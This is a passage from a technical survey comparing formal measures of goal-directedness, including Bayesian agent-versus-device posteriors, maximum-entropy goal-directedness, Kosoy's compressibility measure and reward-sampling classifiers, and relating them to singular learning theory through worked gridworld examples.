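| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Each nat of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The difference for the walk straight to the magenta balloon is 6.85, so an agent is about 940 times as probable as a device. The slow route to the blue balloon is also classed as an agent's behaviour, because a system that only reacted would have been unlikely to reach it.

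The triangle whose walk changed direction looks like an agent only if the observer assumes that its goal can change. Orseau and colleagues used a prior under which the goal changes at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without that assumption, the agent explanation takes 92.14 nats and the triangle looks like a device.

For the random walk, the posterior is 92% in favour of a device, but both explanations predict the moves worse than guessing, which would have a loss of 138.6 nats. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the posterior can only rank the classes, not show whether either fits well. These walks illustrate the formula but are a weak test of it, because the experimenters chose both the routes and the four possible goals. Xu and Rivera also note that the evidence is limited to small gridworlds.

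### The comparison as a difference of free energies

M_d and M_g each add up, over a class of explanations, the prior weight times the probability given to the behaviour. The quantity Z(U) did the same for a region of weights, so −log M is a free energy. Orseau and colleagues don't use the term, but dividing their formula through by M_g gives

P(agent | behaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(F_agent − F_device)).

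The costs in the table are these free energies. If the observer doesn't start with even odds, the difference between the free energies shifts by a constant, the logarithm of the starting odds.

When the number of decisions n is large, the free energy formula then applies to each class, with the average negative log probability per decision as the loss. This assumes that the explanations have continuous parameters to estimate and that the decisions behave like independent draws. In the maze models, λ can be calculated directly. The formula above gives probability 1/(T + 1) to an agent that always takes the single best action. The negative log of this probability is log(T + 1), so λ = 1. A device that makes the same move all T times it meets a context gets probability 6/[(T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3)], so λ = 3 for every context it visits repeatedly.

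Now take a device class with λ = 5 and an agent class with λ = 2. Suppose that the best agent model predicts each decision 0.03 nats less well than the best device model, perhaps because the mouse hugs the walls on its way to the cheese. Then

F_device − F_agent ≈ 3 log n − 0.03 n.

The difference peaks at 10.8 nats after 100 decisions, which favours an agent by about 50,000 to 1. It falls to zero when n/log n = 100, at about 647 decisions, and after 1,000 decisions the odds are about 10,700 to 1 in favour of a device. The smaller terms that the formula leaves out matter here, because each nat moves the crossover by about 40 decisions. An observer who started with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an agent would begin to favour a device about 90 decisions later than one who started with even odds.

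The mouse's policy was the same throughout, but by then the observer had enough evidence to justify the more complicated explanation. The same will happen to any goal that describes a policy only approximately, as long as the device class contains the policy itself, though it may take a long time. Listing the maze-solving network's 3.5 million weights at 16 bits each would take about 39 million nats. At a gain of 0.03 nats per decision, the device explanation would offset that length within 1.3 billion decisions, or sooner if the policy has a shorter description.

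### Two different posteriors

A network's LLC does not measure the complexity of the agent or the device in this calculation, because it comes from a different posterior. Orseau and colleagues use an observer's posterior over explanations of behaviour, given the decisions of a finished system. Singular learning theory uses a posterior over the network's own weights, given the training examples or the episodes scored by regret. The λ = 2 in the example measures how much the observer has to estimate to describe a goal-seeker. "It wants the cheese" could perfectly predict the policy of a network with an LLC of 1,000, and that explanation would be no more complex than it would be for a tiny network.

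Joining the two posteriors would take some construction. One way is to let the devices be all networks with the same architecture, weighted by the prior φ(w). The device average becomes

M_d = ∫ φ(w) · Π π_w(a_t | o_t) dw,

where Π multiplies over the recorded decisions. This is the Z of singular learning theory, for a network learning to imitate the trained network's decisions. The imitation loss is essentially the divergence that Ji and colleagues used, so an LLC measured with it estimates the λ of the device explanation. Strictly it is an upper limit, since weights elsewhere might compute the same policy with a lower λ. If it came to 500 instead of 5, the crossover in the example would move from 647 decisions to about 203,000.

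This report derives this construction from the two definitions. It assumes an accurate LLC estimate and supplies only the device's half of the comparison. Computing F_agent still requires candidate rewards and an environment model.

Given those, a researcher could also treat the log-odds, F_device − F_agent, as an observable. For each setting of the weights drawn near w₀, they would run the policy, explain its behaviour both ways and compute the log-odds. The average would show whether nearby networks also look like agents. It is harder to tell whether learning favours agents over devices. Elliott and colleagues compare the free energies of small neighbourhoods around two local minima. A general comparison of agents with devices would require classifying the policy at every minimum that matters and adding up the posterior weight for each class.

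### Rocks, small choices and weak players

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for blocking it, so the method may count the rock as an agent. Their causal definition excludes the rock because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Whether the rock counts as an agent depends on the device class. Suppose the rock is a system with four possible outputs that produces the blocking one 20 times in the same context. With the classes used for the maze, the device explanation gives this behaviour a probability of 1/1,771. The agent explanation, with blocking as one of four equally weighted goals, gives it about 1/84, so the odds favour calling the rock an agent by 21 to 1. A prior over programs would probably reverse this, because "always do the same thing" is about as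 short as a program can be. This answers the objection for rocks, but it helps less when behaviour fits a goal by accident and its mechanism takes a long time to describe, so the objection still applies to those cases.

The other objection concerns very small behaviours. If a system makes a single two-way choice, its policy already has a very short description that no goal can compress further. The maze formulas support this. With two actions, one context and one best action for each goal, both classes give any record the probability 1/[(T + 1) · C(T, T₊)], so the posterior stays at 1/2 however many decisions are observed.

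The model of error is also crude. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster is plainly trying to win but makes many poor moves because they overlook things. The model treats all wrong moves as equally likely, whether they lose a pawn or the game. MacDermott and colleagues replace it with a model derived from the principle of maximum entropy. Neither change deals with mistaken beliefs, which are central to Dennett's account. The general definition of Orseau and colleagues allows an agent to be uncertain about its environment, but the agents in their experiments know the maze.

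### Attributing beliefs as well as goals

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) explain a policy by a *teleo-environment*, which combines the world that the system supposedly believes it is in with an event that counts as success. They permit the attribution if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in that supposed world. This test does not depend on the real environment. A mouse that heads for the corner while the cheese lies elsewhere may want the corner, or it may want cheese and believe that cheese is always in the corner, whatever the picture shows. Both attributions make the same policy optimal, and McGregor and colleagues accept both because they regard choosing between them as part of taking a stance.

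The beliefs attributed to a system should also change sensibly as it gains experience. McGregor and colleagues prove that they can, by following Bayes' rule with the added assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose a system succeeds at its first step with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, it needs action A to succeed again, and if it fails, it needs action B to succeed at all. It can't tell whether the first step succeeded. One success is enough, so it should choose B, as if it were sure that the first step had failed.

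Their main result, which bears directly on Orseau and colleagues' work, is that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. One such environment is a world in which the system can't succeed if it departs at all from what it actually does. Saying that the lectern wants to stay in its spot is an attribution of this type. Conversely, only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal, because an optimal policy that randomizes is a mixture of deterministic ones that do equally well. For example, a mouse that wants to reach the top-left corner and chooses evenly between "up" and "left" does no better than one that always goes up first.

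The proofs are in the mathematical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which also gives an exception for systems with limited memory. A driver who must take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember passing the first, will fail by always turning off or by never turning off. The uniquely best policy is to turn off at random, with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

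The companion paper concludes that the result calls into question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. This seems too strong as a reply to Orseau and colleagues, who never claimed that only agents have a goal that fits their behaviour. They consider how long a description the goal needs, and a goal that spells out every move needs about as long a description as the device it replaces. A goal that gives every outcome the same reward has a short description, but it makes all four moves equally good, so the model predicts each with probability 1/4, which is no better than chance.

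The theorem does show that separating agents from devices depends entirely on the prior over goals. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to rank attributions, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on what a system can compute. Orseau and colleagues do have a ranking, but in their experiments it came from a list of four balloons, and a network's weights don't supply such a list.

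Even with a well-chosen prior, the observer only has explanations of past behaviour. Commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary of Dennett for AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah objects that predicting a system successfully so far is no reason to expect success in circumstances unlike any seen before. In reply, jbkjr says we can require the explanation to hold in new situations too, but agrees that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside and what its training favours. For the mouse whose cheese is always in the corner, further observation doesn't change the prior odds between the "cheese" and "corner" explanations.

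## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett's view that goals are worth attributing when they predict behaviour, but they ask a narrower question than Orseau and colleagues. They take one utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and measure how much better it predicts the mouse's moves than guessing does. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), needs no prior over goals and no class of devices, and the only alternative they test against is that the mouse picks every move at random.

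### The most random policy at each level of success

We can't predict an imperfect mouse's moves from its goal alone, so MacDermott and colleagues model a goal-seeker at every level of competence. For each achievable average utility, they take the policy with the highest *entropy* that achieves it. A policy's entropy is the average of −log π(a | o), summed over its decisions, and it is highest when every action is equally likely. Choosing the most random policy at each level adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond its goal and competence.

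For a single decision, these model policies have the form

m_κ(a | o) ∝ exp(κ Q(o, a)),

where Q(o, a) is the expected utility of action a on observation o. The *rationality parameter* κ sets the level of competence. (The original paper writes β, which above stands for the inverse temperature.) At κ = 0 the model guesses, at large κ it nearly always takes the best action, and at negative κ it prefers the worst. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If three moves are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, then at κ = 5 the model makes them with probabilities of about 62%, 38% and 0.4%. The error model of Orseau and colleagues would treat the last two as equally likely, which is why it described a weak chess player badly.

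When there are several decisions, Q must also count what the mouse can do next. *Soft value iteration* computes it backwards from the last decision:

Q_t(s, a) = E[U_t + V_{t+1}(s′)], with V_t(s) = (1/κ) log Σ_a exp(κ Q_t(s, a)).

Here U_t is the utility received at step t and s′ is the next situation. For positive κ, V is a softened maximum. It is close to the value of the best action when κ is large, and it rises with the number of good actions.

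MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best model policy minus that of guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max_κ E_π[ Σ_t ( log m_κ(a_t | s_t) − log(1/k) ) ].

Here k is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that arise when the mouse follows its actual policy π.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or its right, each equally likely, and makes one move. Suppose it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model policy with the same average utility has κ = log 2 and also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The model's accuracy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for guessing, and MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the model with infinite κ predicts it perfectly, and MEG is 0.69 nats.

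### Only the average utility counts

The score also has a simpler form. MacDermott and colleagues do not state it, but it can be derived from their equations. The logarithm of the model policy is κ(Q_t − V_t), and on average Q_t equals U_t + V_{t+1}. Adding up the steps therefore cancels every V except the first, which depends on where the mouse starts and not on what it does. The policy enters the score only through its average utility u, and taking the maximum over κ gives

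MEG_U(π) = n log k − H(u),

where n is the number of decisions and H(u) is the highest entropy of any policy with average utility u. The derivation assumes that the mouse can see the full state of its environment, as it can in the grid.

This form implies several properties that MacDermott and colleagues prove separately. Multiplying the utility by a nonzero number or adding a constant changes the value of u at each level but not which policies share a level, so the score stays the same. If κ were fixed at 1, rescaling the utility would change the score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese would then have a predictive accuracy of −0.13, and doubling the utility would raise it to −0.018, even though the mouse's behavior is the same. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, doubling the utility would lower the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

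The entropy H(u) and MEG both lie between 0 and n log k. MEG reaches the upper limit when only one deterministic policy achieves utility u, such as when that policy is uniquely optimal. In an open grid, the best policy is rarely unique. From a cell five rows below the cheese and five columns to its right, there are 252 shortest paths of ten moves, so a perfect mouse scores 10 log 4 − log 252 = 8.3 nats. With the cheese ten cells away along a row, there is only one shortest path, and the same mouse scores 13.9 nats. Comparing scores between environments, or between layouts of one environment, can therefore mislead.

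A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because only one policy achieves the lowest possible utility. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because MEG measures how unlikely a level of performance is to happen by chance, and a mouse is unlikely to miss the cheese every time by chance. They add that the score can be given a minus sign when the policy does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar signed scale. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities, so that 1 means full goal-directedness, 0 means random performance and a negative value means worse than random.

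If the mouse can't affect the utility, every policy has the same average utility, including the random policy. The random policy has entropy n log k, so MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, so all behaviour is equally directed at it. The scores are equal because they are all zero, which means the goal doesn't help predict behaviour. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, and suggest that the answer then depends on how we formalize the situation. If the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, MEG is again zero.

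The simpler form also shows that preferences that don't affect the utility leave MEG unchanged. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a test in which a language model could reach its goal by either of two equally short paths, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. If the utility rewards only reaching the goal, a preference for either path would not change MEG. Detecting an interest in the key would require a utility function that includes the key.

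### What the mouse can observe

The formula requires a description of what the mouse observes and what its moves affect. MacDermott and colleagues represent this with a *causal influence diagram*, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines as a graph of decisions, utilities and other variables. Its arrows show which variables influence which, and a decision has no rule for setting its value until a policy supplies one. For the mouse, an arrow runs from the cheese's position to the move, both influence whether the mouse gets the cheese, and that determines the utility.

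The choice of variables can change the score even when the mouse and its behaviour stay the same. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese but always follows its smell, which points the right way 80% of the time. If the diagram feeds the cheese's true position into the decision, the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 and scores 0.19. If the diagram feeds in the smell instead, the mouse takes the best available action every time and scores 0.69.

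The natural choice of observation for a neural network is the picture it receives. With that choice, a network that misreads pictures can score as low as one that reads them correctly and often ignores the cheese, so a low MEG doesn't show that a goal is absent. MacDermott and colleagues similarly note that the score may be misleadingly low if a system pursues an outcome that nobody thought to measure.

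Rajcic and Søgaard argue that MEG becomes intractable to compute when agents' choices depend on each other. In their example, two mice compete for the cheese, and each chooses its move based on what the other is likely to do. If the second mouse's policy is fixed, we can treat that mouse as part of the environment and compute MEG for the first as usual. But the result holds only for that policy, and we have to know the policy to compute it.

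### Two goals that tie

Now suppose the mouse has a corner to its left in every episode, and the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right otherwise. The mouse always goes left.

For a utility that rewards reaching the corner, "always left" is uniquely optimal, so MEG is log 2 = 0.693. For a utility that rewards getting the cheese, the model policies go towards the cheese with a fixed probability p, wherever the cheese is. The mouse goes towards the cheese in 90% of episodes, so the accuracy is 0.9 log p + 0.1 log(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.9, where it equals −0.325. MEG is therefore 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, which is lower than for the corner utility, so the corner explains the behaviour better.

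If the cheese is on the left 99% of the time, the cheese goal's score rises to 0.64, and if it is always on the left, both goals score 0.69. The mouse's policy stays the same while the distribution of situations changes. MEG can also be read as evidence per episode. When the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the corner goal leads by 0.33 nats per episode, or about 325 nats after 1,000 episodes. When the cheese is always on the left, the lead is zero however many episodes we record.

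The tie is a familiar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations and is the source of the maximum-entropy method that MEG adapts. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and that some call for different behaviour only in states the demonstrator never visited. The same tie arises on the training episodes of a network trained with the cheese always in the corner. Breaking it requires situations in which the goals conflict. We can run a trained network there without retraining it, but someone must choose the situations and decide how often each occurs.

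A network's weights supply the policy, but computing MEG also requires one or more candidate utility functions, a distribution of starting situations, and either a causal model of the environment or the ability to run other policies in it.

### When nobody knows the utility function

When we suspect that a system is pursuing something but can't say what, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on a chosen set of *target variables*. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or it makes no difference. The first two always give the same score and the third gives zero, so the 80% mouse still scores 0.19.

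A system that pursues a distant outcome may also appear to pursue the steps towards it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect the target T only through some intermediate variables S, its MEG for S is at least as high as its MEG for T. The proof assigns each value of S the average utility of the resulting values of T. This new utility function has the same average as the original under every policy, so every utility function over T has an equivalent over S. Researchers can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal in nearer outcomes, if the system can affect the goal only through those outcomes. But a high MEG for S doesn't show that the system values S for its own sake.

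The targets shouldn't include the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy would then be maximally directed towards doing what it does, given a flexible enough class of utilities. McGregor and colleagues similarly found a suitable world and goal for every deterministic policy.

Computing MEG is simple in principle when the utility is known. The algorithm starts with some κ, finds the model policy by soft value iteration, and compares its average utility with that of the actual policy. It then raises κ if the actual policy does better and lowers κ if the model policy does better. Accuracy is a concave function of κ, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. When the utility is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with κ. This search can stop at a local maximum that isn't global, so its result is only a lower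 bound. Recorded episodes of the actual policy are enough to measure how well a model policy predicts it, but finding the model policies requires running them in the environment.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent must get from the top left corner to the top right. The top-row squares between them are a cliff, and wind sometimes blows the agent one square upwards. The agent loses 10 points for each step on the cliff and 1 for each step elsewhere, and gains 10 at the goal. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured MEG, in nats, for an optimal policy each time.

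| Size of the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The first column of scores mostly falls as the goal grows, although it rises slightly at the end. The second column stays high because the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well. In the first row, the best utility function found scores lower than the actual reward. If the neural network could represent that reward, the search missed a better solution.

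In the other experiment, the agent acted at random on a proportion ε of steps and otherwise took the best action. At ε = 0.1, MEG was only 2.4 for the actual reward but 26.1 for the best utility found, probably because MEG depends on average utility. Random steps beside a cliff lose the agent many points, so MEG for the actual reward can be low even when the agent is plainly heading for the goal. A utility without such a severe penalty for the cliff could still predict where the agent is going. These experiments ran on a laptop, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in larger environments.

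### Averaging the score over nearby weights

Once the environment, the utility and the starting situations are fixed, every setting of the weights w determines a policy π_w, and every policy determines a score. MEG is then a function of the weights:

f(w) = MEG_U(π_w).

That makes MEG an observable. The observables in *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measure the loss associated with one component of a language model, while *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to reward models, which learn to score responses from people's preferences. Elliott and colleagues propose using general observables for agents too. That MEG is an observable follows from the definitions of the two terms, but it is not a published result. MEG's posterior average exists because the score always lies between 0 and n log k and depends on the weights regularly enough to be integrated.

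A researcher could estimate this average by sampling, as for the log-odds of an agent against a device, and the simpler form of MEG requires less computation. The curve n log k − H(u) doesn't depend on the network, so the researcher can compute it once and then needs only an average utility for each new draw.

Suppose first that the utility is the reward used in training and the situations are those of the training episodes. The average utility is then the best attainable reward minus the regret, so MEG is a function of regret and adds no new information about the network. We can even predict its average from the LLC. The slope of MEG with respect to average utility is κ, and moving from the trained weights w₀ to weights drawn from the posterior raises regret by λ/(nβ) on average. To a first approximation, the average MEG is therefore below the trained network's MEG by

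κλ/(nβ).

With κ = 20, λ = 30 and nβ = 1,000, the difference is 0.6 nats. The approximation assumes that w₀ is a local minimum of regret and that the changes in regret are small. It fails for an optimal policy, where κ is infinite.

MEG can add information when it is computed on situations that differ from those in training. Suppose training always puts the cheese on the left, next to the corner, and we compute MEG for cheese with the cheese on either side equally often. A network that goes left in training and follows the cheese when it moves scores 0.69, and one that always goes left scores 0. If networks drawn from the posterior are split evenly between these two kinds, the average is 0.35 and the scores are far apart. If instead every network chooses at random when the cheese is on the right, every score is 0.13. The spread shows whether nearby networks that do equally well in training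 have different goals, so it could be used to measure how far the training data determine the goal.

A narrow spread would need careful interpretation, because the localized posterior pulls every draw towards w₀ and the networks might agree only because they are nearly identical. Repeating the calculation with a weaker pull would test this. If the spread kept growing as the pull weakened, the pull had been limiting it, not the data. The draws could also agree because sampling had damaged them all, leaving policies that score close to zero for every goal. Ji and colleagues' results make this a real possibility in large models, so the researcher should check that each sampled network still does well in training. Even a narrow spread that passed both checks would describe only the neighbourhood of w₀, and a network with another goal and equally low regret could exist elsewhere in weight space.

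### An exponential over actions and another over weights

Both MEG and the regret posterior use an exponential to turn scores into probabilities. MEG's model policy gives an *action* a probability proportional to exp(κQ), while the regret posterior gives a *setting of the weights* a density proportional to exp(−nβG_n(w))φ(w). With utilities of 1 and −1 and κ = log 2, MEG's policy makes a move towards the cheese four times as likely as a move away. A network that always goes to the cheese has a regret of 0, and one that does so 80% of the time has a regret of 0.4. At nβ = 10 and equal prior density, the first network has about 55 times the posterior density of the second.

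Randomness in a mouse's choices is separate from uncertainty about which network we have. The mouse moves at random when κ is zero. If nβ is zero, the posterior over weights equals the prior, which may put almost all its probability on networks that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation. The posterior can also concentrate on networks that all act at random, if no policy does better.

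Both exponentials come from treating control as a problem of probability. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a version that gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its chance of occurring times the exponential of its total reward. This version favours gambles when outcomes are random. Suppose one path gives a certain reward of 1 and another gives 3 or −3 with equal probability. Averaging the exponentials and taking the logarithm gives the gamble a value of log(½e³ + ½e⁻³) = 2.3, more than the certain reward. MEG averages over outcomes before applying the exponential, so the gamble's value is 0. The regret posterior also avoids favouring gambles, because its exponent contains an average regret.

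Neither the policy that Levine derives nor MEG's model policies depend on how a network encodes them. But in the regret posterior, a policy is more probable when more settings of the weights compute it. Settings that go to the cheese 80% of the time have one fifty-fifth the probability density of settings that always do, but if they filled 100 times the volume, their total probability would be nearly twice as high.

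## Reward compressibility and the volume of good policies

Under some definitions, a policy is goal-directed if a reward accounts for it and takes far fewer words to state than the policy would. These definitions also depend on how many policies do well under that reward.

In the 11 × 11 grid with the goal always in the top-left corner, a deterministic policy is a list of 120 moves, one for each other cell, and takes 240 bits to write out at two bits per move. The 20 other cells in the corner's row and column have one best move each, and the remaining 100 have two, "up" and "left". So 2^100 of the 2^240 possible lists are optimal from every starting cell, and a list drawn at random is optimal with probability 2^−140, a rarity of 140 bits. If the reward "get to the corner quickly" takes 20 bits to state, subtracting these from the 140 leaves a gain of 120 bits. MEG does not subtract the length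 of the utility function.

### Searching over every goal

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, applies this idea to all goals that a computer could evaluate. Her tentative measure of how agentic a policy π is reads

g(π) := sup_{U,M} ( min_{π′ : E_{ζ_M π′}[U] ≥ E_{ζ_M π}[U]} K(π′) − K(U, M) ).

K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. U is a computable utility function with values between 0 and 1. M is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and it determines a prior ζ_M over environments that favours those with short programs. U and M represent the goal and beliefs attributed to the system. For each pair, the inner minimum is the length of the shortest policy whose expected utility is at least that of π. The formula subtracts the length of the goal and beliefs from this minimum,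 and "sup" takes the highest result over all pairs. A policy scores highly if it does well on a simple goal and no simple policy does as well.

One of Kosoy's variants replaces the shortest policy with a probability:

g′(π) := sup_{U,M} ( log 1/Pr_{π′∼ξ}[E_{ζ_M π′}[U] ≥ E_{ζ_M π}[U]] − K(U, M) ).

Here ξ is a distribution over policies that favours short programs, so the first term measures how rarely a policy drawn from ξ does as well as π. Up to a constant, g is at least as large as g′, because the shortest policy that does as well contributes about 2^−K(π′) to the probability.

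A computable policy's score, g, can exceed the policy's description length by at most a constant. Kosoy therefore interprets g as the number of bits in the description that contribute to the policy's agency. AIXI, an uncomputable idealized agent that maximizes expected utility over all computable environments, has an infinite score.

Neither formula needs a candidate reward or an environment model, because both search over every possibility. A network's policy determines its score, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. The weights alone are therefore enough to define the score, which is not true of MEG. But no program can compute K for every input, or compute the prior ζ_M exactly, so the score cannot be computed from the weights.

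The score depends heavily on the choice of ξ. Suppose the mouse follows the rule "up if you can, otherwise left", and we draw policies uniformly from the 2^240 lists. A contrived reward for making exactly those moves is about as short as the rule, say 20 bits, and only one list does as well on it. Its score is 240 − 20 = 220 bits, compared with 120 for the corner. Commenters on *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's alignment proposal, point out this weakness of a uniform baseline and agree that a simplicity prior fixes it. Because the rule is a short program, a simplicity prior gives it a probability of about 2^−20, which lowers the contrived reward's score to about zero.

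The corner's score also drops to about zero, since the same short rule is optimal for reaching the corner. That seems right for a mouse that follows a simple rule, but harder to accept for one that plans. A commenter on Kosoy's post observes that a program that searches every plan for the best one under U is hardly longer than U itself, so it would score close to zero even though it clearly pursues a goal. Kosoy agrees and calls the version with unlimited computation a toy model. A realistic version would also count computing time, as the speed prior does.

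### Sampling rewards and optimizing them

Xu and Rivera avoid the search over all programs by sampling. Their ratio is

ρ(π) = P(π | draw a reward, then optimize it) / P(π | draw a policy directly).

(The original notation for ρ is G, which stands for regret above.) Suppose a mouse in one of two cells, A and B, can stay or cross at each step, and its reward depends only on the cell it ends up in. There are four deterministic policies, each with probability 1/4 when drawn directly. If a random reward favours A, the best policy stays in A and crosses from B. If it favours B, the best policy stays in B and crosses from A. Drawing a reward at random therefore gives each of these two policies probability 1/2, twice their probability when drawn directly, so ρ = 2. "Always stay" and "always cross" are never optimal, so for them ρ = 0.

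Rewards can be *dense*, with a random value for every transition, or *sparse*, with values for only a few. Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity. In the 11 × 11 grid, suppose the sampler rewards one of the 121 cells at random and then picks at random among the optimal policies. For a policy that always takes a shortest path to the corner, ρ = 2^140/121, and log₂ ρ is about 133, which is the rarity of 140 bits minus the 6.9 bits needed to name one of the 121 cells. In this example, the ratio has the same form as g′, with a uniform baseline and a list of 121 goals. The list excludes the contrived reward because it contains no reward for making particular moves.

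The two probabilities can rarely be computed directly, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies in each way and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having been optimized for a reward, then ρ = p/(1 − p). In the two-cell example, p = 2/3 gives ρ = 2. The trained classifier needs only a policy as input, but training it requires the environment, a distribution over rewards and many optimized policies.

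They first tried this on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. They computed an optimal policy for half of the environments and used a random policy in the other half. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed put, followed by how many states could be reached from those it visited. Policies optimized for a reward stayed put less and visited states from which more states could be reached, as earlier work on power-seeking had predicted. The same features were not enough to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

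In less structured environments, even the basic distinction became hard to detect. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 rewards for an environment, and the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, about as often as it would under uniform sampling. But an environment with ten states and four actions has about a million policies, so a policy with ρ = 100 would appear only about once in 10,000 draws. The result therefore doesn't rule out quite large values of ρ.

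A larger experiment used Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers could tell policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense rewards. Xu and Rivera then changed 70 to 80 actions in each of a set of trained policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings should have fallen, but they hardly changed. They also stayed the same when Xu and Rivera swapped the actions in a way that preserved where the taxi stood still. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays put. This is strong evidence against the classifier as a measure of goal-directedness, but weaker evidence against the ratio it estimates.

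Finally, they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, computing the loss either on every token (a word or part of a word) or on one random token per text. A classifier given the model's internal activations could identify which loss had been used. It also worked on models tuned on a second set of problems, where it placed models trained on ten tokens per text between the other two kinds. This shows that activations contain information about the training signal. It provides little evidence about goals, because a model trained on one token per text is still learning to predict tokens, and nobody checked whether its policy was near-optimal for a simple reward.

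### Random weights in place of random policies

The closest link to singular learning theory comes from changing the baseline again. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define an agent's intelligence, for a given loss function, as minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy has no greater loss. They leave the distribution of random policies open, though they suggest a simplicity prior. Suppose we draw weights w from the prior φ and use the policies π_w that those weights compute. With regret G(w) as the loss, the volume law then gives, for small ε,

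−log Pr_{w∼φ}[G(w) ≤ ε] = λ log(1/ε) − (m − 1) log log(1/ε) + constant.

The left-hand side is the rarity of policies with regret at most ε. To leading order, it grows as λ log(1/ε). Here λ is the learning coefficient of the regret and m is its multiplicity. This result is derived from the two definitions and is not a published theorem about goal-directedness. It assumes that φ is positive and bounded on a bounded region of weights, that regret is an analytic function of the weights, and that some weights in the region have zero regret.

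For example, suppose two weights u and v are drawn uniformly from the square [−1, 1]² and ε = 0.01. If regret is u², good policies are those with |u| ≤ 0.1, which fill a tenth of the square, so the rarity is −log 0.1 = 2.30 nats. If regret is u² + v², good policies fill a disc of radius 0.1, which covers 0.785% of the square, so the rarity is 4.85 nats. The leading term gives 2.30 and 4.61 nats, since λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. If regret is u²v², λ is again 1/2, but the zero-regret lines u = 0 and v = 0 cross, and good policies fill about a third of the square, so the rarity is only 1.11 nats.

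The constant is small in these examples but can be large in a real network. With 100 weights, each between −1 and 1, and regret equal to the sum of their squares, the leading term at ε = 0.01 is 230 nats and the true rarity is 391 nats. An estimate of λ alone would miss the other 161 nats, though it might still show how rarity changes as ε gets smaller. It would not show how rare good policies are at a given ε.

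The relevant λ is also a property of the whole region of weights. It equals the smallest LLC among points with zero regret, and the trained network may not be at such a point. If the trained network does have zero regret, the volume around it is only part of the total, so its LLC is an upper bound on how fast rarity grows. For a policy that is far from optimal, the law for small ε doesn't apply. The volume would have to be measured directly, and drawing random networks until one does well is infeasible when each has probability e^−391 of doing so.

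Above all, the calculation needs the reward in advance and subtracts no penalty corresponding to K(U, M). Without that penalty, a contrived reward for making exactly the network's own moves would often score best, because few other weights compute the same moves. The volume also cannot distinguish a reward for reaching the cheese from a reward for reaching a corner that always held it, because the two regrets are the same function of the weights. Only the length of each reward's description could distinguish them, and that length depends on the language used to describe rewards.

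### Description length in a singular model

Rarity among random weights is itself a description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove this for networks that assign probabilities to data. They consider a sender who transmits n examples in two parts, first a description of a probability distribution and then the data, encoded using that distribution. The *redundancy* R_n is the extra length compared with a code based on the true distribution. Their theorem states that some two-part code achieves

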